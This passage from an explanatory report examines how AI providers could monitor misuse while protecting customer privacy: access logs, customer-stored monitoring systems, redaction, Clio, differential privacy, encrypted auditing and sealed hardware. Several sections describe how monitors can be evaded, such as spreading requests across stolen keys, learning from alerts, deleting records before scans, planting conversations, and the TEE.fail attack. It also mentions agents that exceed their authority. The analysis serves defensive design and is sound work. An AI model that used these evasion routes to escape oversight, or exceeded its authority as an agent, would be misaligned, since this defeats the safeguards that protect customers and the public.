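A signed log can prove that nobody has changed or removed an entry since it was added. This is valuable once a dispute has begun, when the provider might want to alter its records. But the log can't prove that the provider recorded every access. Anthropic says it has set up the internal tools that can reach customers' content to log each view. If engineers build a new tool and forget this step, an employee could read thousands of messages without leaving a record, and the log's proofs would still be valid. Something similar happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where one internal setting turned off both logging and the biological-weapons classifiers.

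An auditor could test for missing entries by planting conversations and having employees open them with every available tool. If she arranged 300 views and all 300 appeared in the feed, she could be about 95% confident that the tools miss fewer than 1% of such views. (If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of recording all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) The result would cover only the tools she knew about, so she would also need a list of every system that can decrypt customers' data, and she would have to rely on the provider to compile it honestly.

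The log also doesn't show whether an entry is true. An employee who opened a conversation out of curiosity could still choose "safety review", and the proofs would preserve the false reason. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often check that a log works correctly but forget to look for evidence of wrongdoing in its entries. A clinic, for example, could ask why reviewers opened 40 of its messages in a week when they usually open one a month.

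Finally, the log records that a reviewer opened a message but not what she does next. She might photograph the screen or remember a patient she knows. Software that blocks copying makes some of this harder, so it would help if Anthropic restored the sentence about it to its retention page. Providers could also show reviewers only the flagged passage at first, with names replaced, and require another logged step to see more. In the lithium case, the reviewer could probably clear the flag after reading two sentences about a safe dose, without learning who the patient was or that she might be pregnant.

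## Monitoring data that the customer stores

A customer learns from an access log that a reviewer has opened its messages, but only afterwards. If the provider kept no copy of the messages, its reviewers could not open them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each designed a system for business customers based on this principle. The customer stores its own prompts and outputs, the provider's software searches them for patterns across many requests, and the customer's staff read whatever the software flags.

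Commercial pressure probably influenced OpenAI and Anthropic to develop alternatives to retaining customer data. In its August risk report, Anthropic predicted that its 30-day retention rule for covered models would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI previewed its alternative five days later, on 19 August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the Wall Street Journal interpreted the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's dissatisfied customers. Some testers also objected to the rule. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests of Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the foundation's secret questions. Anthropic announced its own alternative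 on 1 September.

### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI already ran classifiers on traffic with zero data retention, but they judged each exchange separately. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing adds a search across related exchanges. For the clinic's inbox agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent sends a patient's email to the model, and the existing classifiers check that exchange.
2. The prompt and output stay on infrastructure the clinic controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that the clinic controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.
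3. Automated review reads the exchange together with related ones, looking for misuse or for an agent that has exceeded its authority.
4. If the software finds a risk, the clinic receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity.
5. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account. The clinic can investigate in its own systems and, if it wants to appeal, choose to show OpenAI the relevant messages.

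Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools could detect it.

OpenAI has not explained how the software decides which exchanges are related, how long the customer must store them, or where the search runs. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* also noted that the company had disclosed little about false positives. OpenAI promised a technical paper for September but does not appear to have published one by the end of November.

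Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that any such system has to retain some data, so "zero retention" describes only what OpenAI keeps. Under this design, the patient's email is still stored, and the clinic is responsible for it.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic has disclosed more about its system, which entered public beta on 23 November. A clinic that turned on all its protections would use it as follows:

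1. The clinic provides storage in its own cloud account, such as Amazon S3, with an encryption key it controls.
2. When the agent uses Claude, the system writes an encrypted record to that storage, and Anthropic promptly deletes its temporary copy. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the record can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning.
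3. Software searches a rolling window of these records for serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic wrote the software but the cloud service runs it, in occasional 15-minute scans. Records from Fable and Mythos models must remain available for 30 days.
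4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the clinic. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, lists its contents as including the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It leaves out the prompts and responses.
5. The clinic's staff review the transcripts and report back to Anthropic, which receives an alert and some metadata but can't open the text.

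The fifth step may be harder than it looks because, according to Exame, the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly. Unless Anthropic provides a separate viewer, the clinic will need an ordinary copy of each conversation to match with the identifiers in the Safety Case. Even that copy would probably lack the full reasoning, which Anthropic usually shows customers only as a summary. In the lithium case, the agent wrote the toxic blood level only in its chain of thought, so the clinic's reviewer might find only a patient's email and the word "urgent".

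Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a patient who hears that her clinic "uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards" doesn't know which of the three apply to her data. Exame reports that Anthropic promises not to use the data to train either models or classifiers, a broader promise about training than the one it made in June.

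Banks in particular wanted to keep the data themselves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, the chief information security officer at Wells Fargo: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

### Four arrangements compared

The first column of the table uses Anthropic's rules for covered models as its example of ordinary retention.

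| | Ordinary 30-day retention | Plain zero data retention | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | With the provider, or with the cloud company that sold the access | Nowhere after processing, unless the customer keeps a copy | With the customer; storage at OpenAI in development | In the customer's cloud account |
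| Who holds the key | The provider, unless the customer supplies one | Nobody, since the provider stores nothing | The customer | The customer |
| What reads it automatically | The provider's software, within and across requests | The provider's software, one request at a time | OpenAI's software, within and across requests | Anthropic's real-time classifiers, plus scans that the cloud service runs |
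| Who may review it | Approved provider staff, for example after a flag | Normally nobody at the provider | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| What the provider learns | Flags, and the text its reviewers open | Classifier results | Category and severity | An alert and metadata |
| Main exceptions | Flagged content for up to two years; legal duties | Suspected child abuse images; at Anthropic, flagged content for up to two years | Suspected child abuse images | Files, batch results and managed agent sessions fall outside it |

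A clinic should ask whether turning on the new safeguards removes Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged content. Anthropic probably couldn't preserve a flagged conversation if it can't open the text, but the clinic should have the exception's removal written into its contract.

Both new systems also store more about the patient than plain zero data retention does. If the clinic moves from plain zero data retention to Anthropic's new system, a record of her email, and perhaps of the agent's guess that she is pregnant, will stay in the clinic's cloud account for a month. Keeping the record there is clearly better than leaving it with Anthropic, but it gives an intruder in the clinic's systems more to steal.

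### What customers could use by December 2026

OpenAI's rollout seems small. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in late November that it had begun in September, apparently for a limited group of companies and with no date for a wider launch. Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI now sells Private Safety Processing as half of a package called Private Intelligence, introduced at its developer conference on 29 September. The other half, Private Inference, is meant to keep data inaccessible to OpenAI even while the model is running. The Chinese news site ifeng described it on 26 November as an alpha test without a published price.

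Anthropic's system is further along. The investment firm Bridgewater, the software company Salesforce and the payments company Stripe tried it privately before the public beta. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) and other trade press reports covered the beta in late November. Eligible customers can use the system on Anthropic's developer platform and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Microsoft Foundry is to follow. In September Anthropic also promised support for Claude Code and for Claude Enterprise, its chat product for organisations, but Exame's list of services in the beta includes neither.

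On Anthropic's own platform, the beta covers requests through the Messages API, the standard way for software to send text to Claude. It doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch processing or sessions of Claude Managed Agents. An engineer who moved the clinic's agent to another interface could therefore accidentally take patients' emails out of the arrangement. Anthropic also checks every organisation's eligibility, and submitting the request form in Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* doesn't guarantee access.

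Customers who can't yet use the new system may qualify for a temporary exception. Under Anthropic's terms of 24 November, eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for internal business applications. Anthropic or the cloud company contacts organisations that qualify, and others can apply. The exception doesn't cover the Mythos models and has no published end date. Anthropic can change or withdraw it, for example in response to misuse.

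If the clinic built its own inbox agent, the agent would probably count as an internal application. If it bought the agent from a software company, that company would need an agreement with Anthropic allowing it to pass the exception on to the clinic. Either way, the clinic should prepare for the exception to end, because it may then have to choose between the new safeguards, ordinary retention and an older model.

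The exception also makes some attacks harder to detect. In August, Anthropic called retention "essential" for catching sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests. From September, it let some customers use the same models without retention. Real-time classifiers still check these customers' traffic, but no monitor can review their past prompts. Vetting may keep attackers from becoming customers, but it doesn't stop them from using a customer's stolen access keys.

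### The software still has to read the text

Even when the customer holds the encryption key, the provider's software has to decrypt the patient's record to scan it. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you". This puts the software closer to the customer, but Anthropic still decides what it scans for.

The customer's key again provides a partial check. If the cloud company logs each use of the key during scans, as Anthropic promises in *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* for chats and files stored in Claude, the clinic could compare the log with the scan times and ask about any entries that don't match. But the log would show only that something unlocked the data, not whether the software sent out an alert of a few words or the whole email.

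Gogia considers the architecture entirely feasible, since security teams have worked from derived signals for a generation, but he expects customers to have trouble verifying it. The Next Web likewise argued in August that nobody outside OpenAI could test the company's central claim before the technical paper appeared. In the conference abstract *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's team for privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges for such systems.

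Software updates pose a significant risk because the provider writes the software and can change the categories it reports. If an update added a category for pregnancy or union organising, the provider could learn that a conversation involved that topic without seeing any of the text. As of September, neither company had published its criteria for classifying something as a cyberattack or unsafe. Customers need a fixed list of categories, advance notice of changes to it, and ideally a way to refuse an update until someone independent has examined it.

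Under these designs the clinic stores the data and reviews the alerts, but the provider still decides what the software searches for. A European regulator might therefore treat the provider as a controller for the scans, subject to the GDPR's restrictions on health data, wherever the email was stored. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says in CBINEWS that such designs may make AI easier to adopt in finance and healthcare, but that compliance with the GDPR and HIPAA depends on the details of each implementation.

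### When the customer is the attacker

A flag sent to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen its key, if an employee is copying client records or if an agent has started deleting backups. It also knows things the provider doesn't, such as whether it has hired someone to test its defences.

If the company is running the fraud, the alert goes to the people committing it. They can dismiss it or, worse, learn from it. If a Safety Case names the flagged transcripts, an attacker can see which of his requests the monitor noticed and word the next ones differently. Real-time classifiers give attackers some of the same information by refusing requests, but an alert about a pattern reveals how the provider connects requests that were not refused.

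Both companies have a partial answer. OpenAI receives the category and severity and can act on them, and Anthropic gets an alert at the same time as the customer. Both also restrict their systems to eligible organisations, which should keep out most openly criminal customers. Neither has explained what happens if a customer deletes its stored records or disables its key just before a scan. The software could presumably report that the records were missing, and the provider could suspend access until they were restored. A provider that relies on customer storage needs a rule like this, because otherwise a guilty customer could stop the monitoring at any time.

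Customers who resell access are a harder case. An honest software company that builds a product on Claude may have one dishonest user among 50,000. The company can investigate that user if it keeps good records, but it also earns money from them, and a small firm may have nobody who can recognise a cyberattack.

Attackers who use several customers' accounts could evade the scans. In the earlier example, a monitor that combined a thief's ten questions estimated a 37% probability, approximately, that he was a thief. If he used stolen keys from ten companies and asked one question through each, every store would contain a single question, and a monitor scanning any one store would estimate a probability no higher than about 3 in 100,000. Comparing alerts between stores wouldn't help, because there would be none. Anthropic justified retention partly by the need to connect activity across accounts,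 and OpenAI mentions attackers who coordinate across them. Separate storage makes it much harder to connect activity across customers, unless the provider compares login locations, payment details and other metadata that it still holds.

### Acting on evidence the provider cannot see

Suppose OpenAI receives the signal "cyberattack, high severity" for 20 customers in a month, and five of them are attackers. OpenAI can't open any of the conversations. Suspending all 20 customers would cut off 15 innocent organisations, while suspending none would let five attacks continue.

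The provider can ask each customer for an explanation. Suppose 12 of the 15 innocent organisations share their messages and clear themselves, while the other three refuse because their messages contain patients' records or legal advice. The five attackers also refuse, so five of the eight refusals come from guilty customers, and a refusal raises the chance of guilt from 25% to 63%. A provider that noticed this would be tempted to suspend everyone who refuses. A clinic would then have to choose between showing its patients' emails to OpenAI and losing the service, although OpenAI describes sharing as the customer's choice.

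Attackers might also share false evidence, since they hold the only copy. A provider could guard against this without keeping any content by storing a hash of each message it processes, the kind of short fingerprint used in transparency logs. It would mix in a secret value before hashing so that nobody could test guesses at the text. If a customer later produced a message as evidence, the provider could use the hash to check that the message hadn't changed. A customer could still leave out damaging messages, so the provider would also need to specify which ones it wanted. Anthropic's transcript identifiers could serve that purpose.

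An outside reviewer could help honest customers who aren't allowed to share flagged messages with the provider. For example, a lawyer or doctor bound by professional secrecy might read the messages and tell the provider only whether the flag was right. Neither company has announced such an arrangement. It would cost money and let one more person read the patient's email, but that seems better than suspending a clinic for keeping patient information confidential.

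The provider also loses much of its ability to measure how well the monitor works. Ordinarily, the provider retains conversations, and its reviewers read the flagged ones to learn which flags were wrong. Under its new system, Anthropic has to rely on customers to report this. Customers may be slow or careless, and dishonest ones will report correct flags as mistakes. Anthropic could still measure errors on invented conversations, and should publish the results, but detectors sometimes do much worse on real text than on test data.

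Gogia says the two companies differed in August over who keeps the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the evidence and the vendor to keep the alert. Anthropic's new system has since moved it most of the way to OpenAI's position. Gogia also warns that zero data retention only moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

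Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company to store and move the data. At ten kilobytes per exchange, 30 days of a clinic's 1,000 daily emails take up about 300 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to keep. Staff time costs much more. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider systemically important worldwide. Those organisations have security teams that are used to handling alerts. At a clinic, a Safety Case about a suspected biological weapon may go to the practice manager, who has to handle it alongside other work.

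### Consumers are left out

Neither system covers people who use a chatbot on a personal account. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that OpenAI's system doesn't apply to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Go and Pro, whose data settings stay the same. Personal Claude accounts also have separate privacy controls. The patient would have less protection if she asked a consumer chatbot whether lithium could harm her pregnancy than if her clinic's agent sent the same question through one of these systems.

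This is partly because large customers have more bargaining power. A large bank can refuse to buy a model until the terms change, while an individual user can only stop using it. Anthropic's announcement lists banks, technology companies and an industry group among those the company consulted, but no organisation representing consumers or patients.

The designs would also need changes to work for individuals. They rely on a security team that can judge whether a colleague or an agent has done something wrong. On a personal account, the person who would receive the alert is usually the one under suspicion. Few individuals could set up their own cloud storage.

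OpenAI's planned storage option would be easier to adapt. A user's phone could hold the key to chats that OpenAI stores. Automated software could search the chats while the phone made the key available, and send OpenAI only a category and severity. Employees could no longer browse the chats, but OpenAI would have to decide, without reading them, whether to close an account or warn someone about a threat. A wrongly suspended user could unlock the flagged chat for a reviewer, much as a business customer can, but she would have to make that choice without a lawyer or a contract, and the chat might be very private.

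## Monitoring without exposing readable content

Even when the clinic stores its own records under Private Safety Processing or Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its staff must open the patient's email after an alert. Four techniques could reduce how much anyone reads. A filter can remove names before a reviewer sees the text, software can limit its reports to large groups of conversations, an outside auditor can run calculations on encrypted data, and special hardware can hide the text from the company that runs the server.

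### Masking names before a person looks

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small model that finds personal details in a text and replaces each one with a label. It covers eight categories: private individuals' names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Anyone can download the model, so the clinic or the provider can run it on its own machines. It labels up to 128,000 tokens in one pass, so masking a transcript should take little computing power.

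On a public benchmark, after OpenAI corrected for labelling errors, the filter found 98.08% of the personal details (recall), and 96.79% of what it masked was personal (precision). If it had an independent 98.08% chance of finding each detail, it would catch everything in a transcript with 20 details only about 68% of the time (0.9808²⁰). Misses probably cluster in difficult texts, which would raise that figure, but many masked transcripts would still contain a stray name or date. Specialised material can be much harder. In one such test, the filter's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, rose from 54% to 96% after OpenAI trained it on a small amount of similar text.

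The filter's eight categories, like HIPAA's Safe Harbor list, don't include health information. Even if the filter worked perfectly, the agent's note would still mention the patient's lithium, bipolar disorder and suspected pregnancy. OpenAI warns that the filter is "not an anonymization tool" and says that human review and further testing remain important for medical text.

Masking can also hide evidence. In OpenAI's sample email, the sender and recipient get the same label. With labels like these, a reviewer of the clinic's transcripts couldn't tell one patient from another unless the provider numbered the labels. But much of the evidence of misuse remains visible. For example, a request to find out where "[name]" lives and when she is alone is still alarming.

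The patient has to trust whoever runs the filter, because the computer it runs on holds the original text. The provider can also keep the masked transcript linked to the account, so it can suspend an attacker without showing the reviewer their name.

### Describing groups of conversations

Anthropic's Clio, which the company introduced in December 2024, produces descriptions of what large groups of people use Claude for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with these main steps:

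1. A model extracts features of each conversation, such as its language and length, and summarises what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts the lists into groups called clusters.
3. It discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
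4. A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

Analysts can then browse the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad topics to narrow ones. If the patient asked Claude about lithium herself, an analyst might see only a cluster called "Answer questions about medication during pregnancy".

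To test the privacy layers, Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 5,000 conversations and had a model grade the text at each stage. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries, and the model found none in the cluster descriptions. The grading model was 98% accurate on a separate set of 1,237 examples.

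Clio also put 94% of 19,476 invented chats in the right broad category, but only 84% of a second set about harmful topics. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices.

These tests measured what Clio reveals when nobody is trying to extract information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio, using invented medical chats mixed with 1,000 real ones. The attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. With Claude models running the copy, the attacker identified the person's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guesses made without Clio's output. The first summaries, which were supposed to omit identifying details, still gave the person's gender in 53% of cases and age in 22%.

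The attack became much weaker with more data. With 100,000 chats and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it extracted the disease from only 2% of the target chats, but every disease it named was correct. The main tests left out Clio's final privacy check, but the researchers tested such checks separately and found they missed major leaks. A minimum group size may not protect the patient, because an attacker can fill the rest of the group with his own accounts.

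Anthropic has since renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights and, in spring 2026, let three outside research institutions run their own studies with it. The company also commissioned a privacy audit, whose testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not consider an attacker who plants conversations before a study, and that more people will be able to do this as Anthropic gives more outsiders access. At Claude's scale the attack would need a great many planted conversations, so the risk to any one patient is probably small, but Clio does not mathematically limit it.

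### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy provides such a limit by adding random noise to published results. Let *D* be a set of conversations and *D′* the same set with one conversation added or removed. A method *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

*Pr* means probability. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. The number δ (delta) allows a tiny chance, often one in a million, that this limit fails.

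Suppose a provider wants to publish how many conversations mentioned lithium. The true count is 40 with one patient's conversation and 39 without it. To satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0, the provider can add a random integer to the count. The integer's probability falls by a factor of e, about 2.72, with each step away from zero.

| Published count | Probability if her conversation is included | Probability if it is not |
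|---|---|---|
| 39 | 17.0% | 46.2% |
| 40 | 46.2% | 17.0% |
| 41 | 17.0% | 6.3% |
| 42 | 6.3% | 2.3% |

In every row, one probability is 2.72 times the other. Someone might know that the other 39 people had asked about lithium and think it equally likely that the patient had or had not. After seeing a count of 40, he would be 73% sure that she had. With ε = 0.1, he would be only 52% sure, but the published count would be off by about 10 on average, instead of less than 1. An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 40,000, but it makes a count of 40 much less useful.

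A provider also has to avoid publishing rare words, because a word that only one person used can identify that person. With ε = 1, the provider could do this by publishing only words whose noisy count is above 14. A word from a single conversation would then have less than a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, while "lithium", with a true count of 40, would almost always appear. The threshold would also hide the name of an unusual poison that only one user had asked about.

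Two systems from Google researchers use this approach to summarise chatbot conversations. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) groups conversations with a differentially private method, takes up to five keywords from each sampled conversation and adds noise to the keyword counts. A model then describes each group using only its most common keywords. *Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) skips the numerical grouping. Instead, a language model proposes topics from the noisy keyword counts and then sorts the conversations into those topics.

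In a comparison of Urania and Calliope, Urania's results got worse quickly at small values of ε, while Calliope mostly produced broader topics. When the noise leaves no usable keywords, Calliope's model suggests topics from its general knowledge. Such a list might look like a finding about users while containing no information about them, so a provider should report how many usable keywords remained. The tests used short requests, tweets, film reviews and news articles, which may be easier to sort than long conversations with an agent. Calliope cost about $175 to run on more than a million short requests, and Urania about $40.

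Both systems protect individual conversations rather than people. If the patient had ten conversations about lithium, the limit on what a result could reveal about all ten together would rise from a factor of 2.72 to 2.72¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is almost no protection. Cohen and colleagues say that protecting a person's whole history is more robust, but they have not yet tested Calliope that way in depth. The guarantee also covers only what the provider publishes. The provider's computers still process every conversation in readable form, so the patient has to trust the provider until it adds the noise.

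### Checking an agent without reading its task

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Whoever holds the key can decrypt the result, which is nearly the same as if the computer had used the original numbers. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to let an outside security company check an agent's actions without seeing them.

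They divide the work into three domains, each with different access:

- The **agent execution domain** runs the agent and supplies the next tool call it wants to make, with the earlier history of the task.
- The **user control domain** reads this material, converts it to numbers and encrypts them. It also keeps the key and decides whether the call may go ahead.
- The **audit service domain** compares the encrypted numbers with encrypted examples of unsafe calls and returns encrypted scores.

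Their system, SealCall, measures how similar a proposed call is to each unsafe example. In a simplified example with two numbers per call, the clinic's agent tries to email a patient's record to an unknown address. That call becomes (0.6, 0.8), and one unsafe example is (0.8, 0.6). The auditor, which sees only encrypted values, multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, getting 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The clinic's software decrypts the score and blocks the email because 0.96 is above its threshold of 0.9. In the configuration the researchers timed, each call becomes 256 numbers, and the auditor compares it with 16 unsafe examples.

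SealCall achieved a mean F1 of 0.840 on 1,252 tool calls from public safety tests. At that setting, it blocked 11.2% of the safe calls. If the clinic's agent made one harmless call for each of its 1,000 daily emails, SealCall would wrongly block about 112 a day. The encrypted and unencrypted versions made the same decision in all 760 comparisons, so encryption didn't cause these errors. A standard statistical classifier using the same information reached an F1 of 0.913 and ran faster under encryption, so a provider could keep the three domains and replace SealCall's scoring method.

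Luo and colleagues found a more serious weakness when they tested whether SealCall could distinguish tool calls the user had authorised from those the user had not, as a monitor for misbehaving agents must. They built 80 situations in which the tool call and the history stayed the same, but a change in the instructions made the call safe or unsafe. Each situation required four decisions, and SealCall did not get all four right in any of them.

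Encrypted scoring took 0.176 seconds per call, about 9,000 times as long as ordinary scoring, which took 19 microseconds. Including text preparation but not network delays, each check took 0.663 seconds on average and sent about 0.46 megabytes back and forth. A large provider could probably afford to run this on 10 million calls a day, which would keep about 20 processor threads like the one in the test busy around the clock with encrypted scoring and transfer about 4.6 terabytes.

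The clinic has to trust the software in its own user control domain, which has access to everything. It also has to trust the auditor to do the calculation honestly, because a dishonest auditor could return a false score without learning anything about the patient. The design doesn't hide the patient's email from the company that runs the agent's model, since the model has to read it. SealCall would therefore help most if the clinic hired a separate security firm and did not want that firm to see patient data.

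### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer where the chip prevents other software, and even the server's administrators, from reading the data in use. Software inside it works with unencrypted text, so a full language model and a monitor can both run there. In 2024 benchmarks of Nvidia's H100 chips, this protection slowed typical language-model queries by only a few per cent.

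Before sending any text, the clinic needs evidence that it is talking to a protected environment running the right program. The process for getting this evidence, remote attestation, works roughly as follows:

1. The chip computes a hash of the program as it loads.
2. It signs the hash, along with a new encryption key for the session, using a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
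3. The clinic's software checks the signature and compares the hash with a published list of approved programs.
4. If they match, it encrypts the patient's email so that only that program can open it.

Several consumer services use versions of this design. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips, and Apple publishes the server software for researchers to inspect. Meta announced Private Processing in 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. Google introduced Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models, later that year. OpenAI's Private Inference has a similar aim for businesses.

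The consumer services are for private assistance, but a provider could put a safety monitor inside the same sealed program. The program would send the answer to the clinic and only a category and severity to the provider. Attestation would help guard against an update that quietly adds a new category, such as pregnancy, because any change to the program changes its hash. The clinic's software could refuse to send more text until an inspector had approved the new version.

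However, a matching hash shows that the program is the approved one, not that it is harmless. Inspectors can read ordinary code to see what it sends out, but nobody can tell from a classifier's weights exactly which conversations it will flag. Inspectors would have to test the classifier on many invented conversations, and the hash would at least ensure that customers get the tested version.

The guarantee also depends on the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in it. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a device that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The chips encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way each time, and the team used these repetitions to work out secret keys, including ones that Intel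 machines use to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an ordinary server pass the clinic's checks as a sealed one.

The attack requires physical access to a server, which Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against. That exclusion is a problem here because the hardware is supposed to keep out the provider or its cloud company, which owns the building. It may be reasonable when the threat is a hacker in another country. Apple tries to reduce the risk by inspecting components before a server goes into use, with an outside observer monitoring part of the process. Sealed hardware currently makes secret reading much harder and more likely to leave evidence, but the patient still has to trust the people with access to the machines.

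### Finding one dangerous account

If one user among millions is planning a poisoning, the provider may need to suspend the account, warn somebody or contact the police. It can't do any of these without knowing which account is involved.

| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | Whom the patient has to trust | Can it identify one account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The full text | Text without listed identifiers | Whoever runs the filter | Yes, if the provider keeps the link to the account |
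| Clio, general use | Full conversations | Descriptions of large groups | The provider and its models | No |
| Differential privacy | Full conversations | Noisy counts and topics | The provider, until it adds the noise | No, if the protection is strong |
| SealCall | Encrypted numbers | Scores that only the customer can decrypt | The customer's own software | Only to the customer |
| Sealed hardware | Text that only the approved program can open | Whatever that program releases | The chip maker, the program's inspectors and anyone with access to the server | Yes, if the program releases an identifier |

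Anthropic removes some of Clio's privacy protections when it uses the tool for safety investigations. Anthropic says that in general use Clio never analyses a specific individual's behaviour. For safety investigations, however, Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff link results to individual accounts. In one investigation, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. The reassuring results from the 5,000-conversation privacy test therefore don't apply to these investigations, which expose more information and rely on access controls instead.

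Even with the minimum group sizes removed, Clio is used to find patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

The definition of differential privacy limits what a provider can detect. Suppose a poisoner has only one conversation in the data, and the provider accepts a false alarm 0.1% of the time when that conversation is absent. With ε = 1 and δ of one in a million, the alarm can go off at most about 0.27% of the time (2.72 × 0.1%) when the conversation is present, so it would miss the poisoner more than 99% of the time. This limit applies to every method that satisfies the definition.

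With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000 and the alarm could be almost perfectly reliable. But the patient would lose her protection too, because the definition treats her conversation and the poisoner's the same way. The guarantee weakens as a person has more conversations, so a long campaign may be detectable even when a single request would not be. Protecting each person's whole history would prevent this weakening for both patients and attackers.

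SealCall can identify a single dangerous tool call, but only the customer can decrypt the score and block the call, which is little help when the customer is the attacker. Alerts about data that the customer stores have the same weakness, but they at least give the auditor a category and severity, which SealCall does not.

Sealed hardware could release an account identifier along with a flag, but the consumer services deliberately make this difficult. Apple, Meta and Google send requests through relays that hide the user's internet address, so the server can't easily tell who sent them. A monitor inside such a service could refuse a dangerous request immediately, but the provider would have trouble closing the sender's account. A business service could instead attach an encrypted account number to each request and have the program release it only after a serious flag. Innocent users flagged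 by mistake would lose their anonymity, so the provider would need a low false positive rate.

Aggregate methods can help lower that rate. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to compare the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers with a separate model's ratings of the same conversations. The classifiers had wrongly flagged groups of conversations about job applications, security-related programming and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Engineers can correct such errors without knowing who wrote the conversations, and correcting false flags reduces the number of innocent people whose text a reviewer might open.

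## Passing content to outside evaluators, police and courts

When a provider finds a dangerous account, it has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. American law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material, but they may choose whether to report most other harms, including threats to kill. Courts can also demand stored conversations for reasons unrelated to safety.

### The duty to report child abuse material

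The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), section 2258A of the federal criminal code, requires a provider with "actual knowledge" of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit that passes reports on to the police. The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. It also raised the maximum fine for a large provider's first knowing and wilful failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000.

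Section 2258A expressly does not require providers to monitor users or scan their messages for the material. One reason to leave scanning voluntary is the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If Congress ordered companies to search, defendants could argue that the companies were acting for the government and needed a warrant.

Many providers scan anyway. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 reports to NCMEC from January to June 2026.

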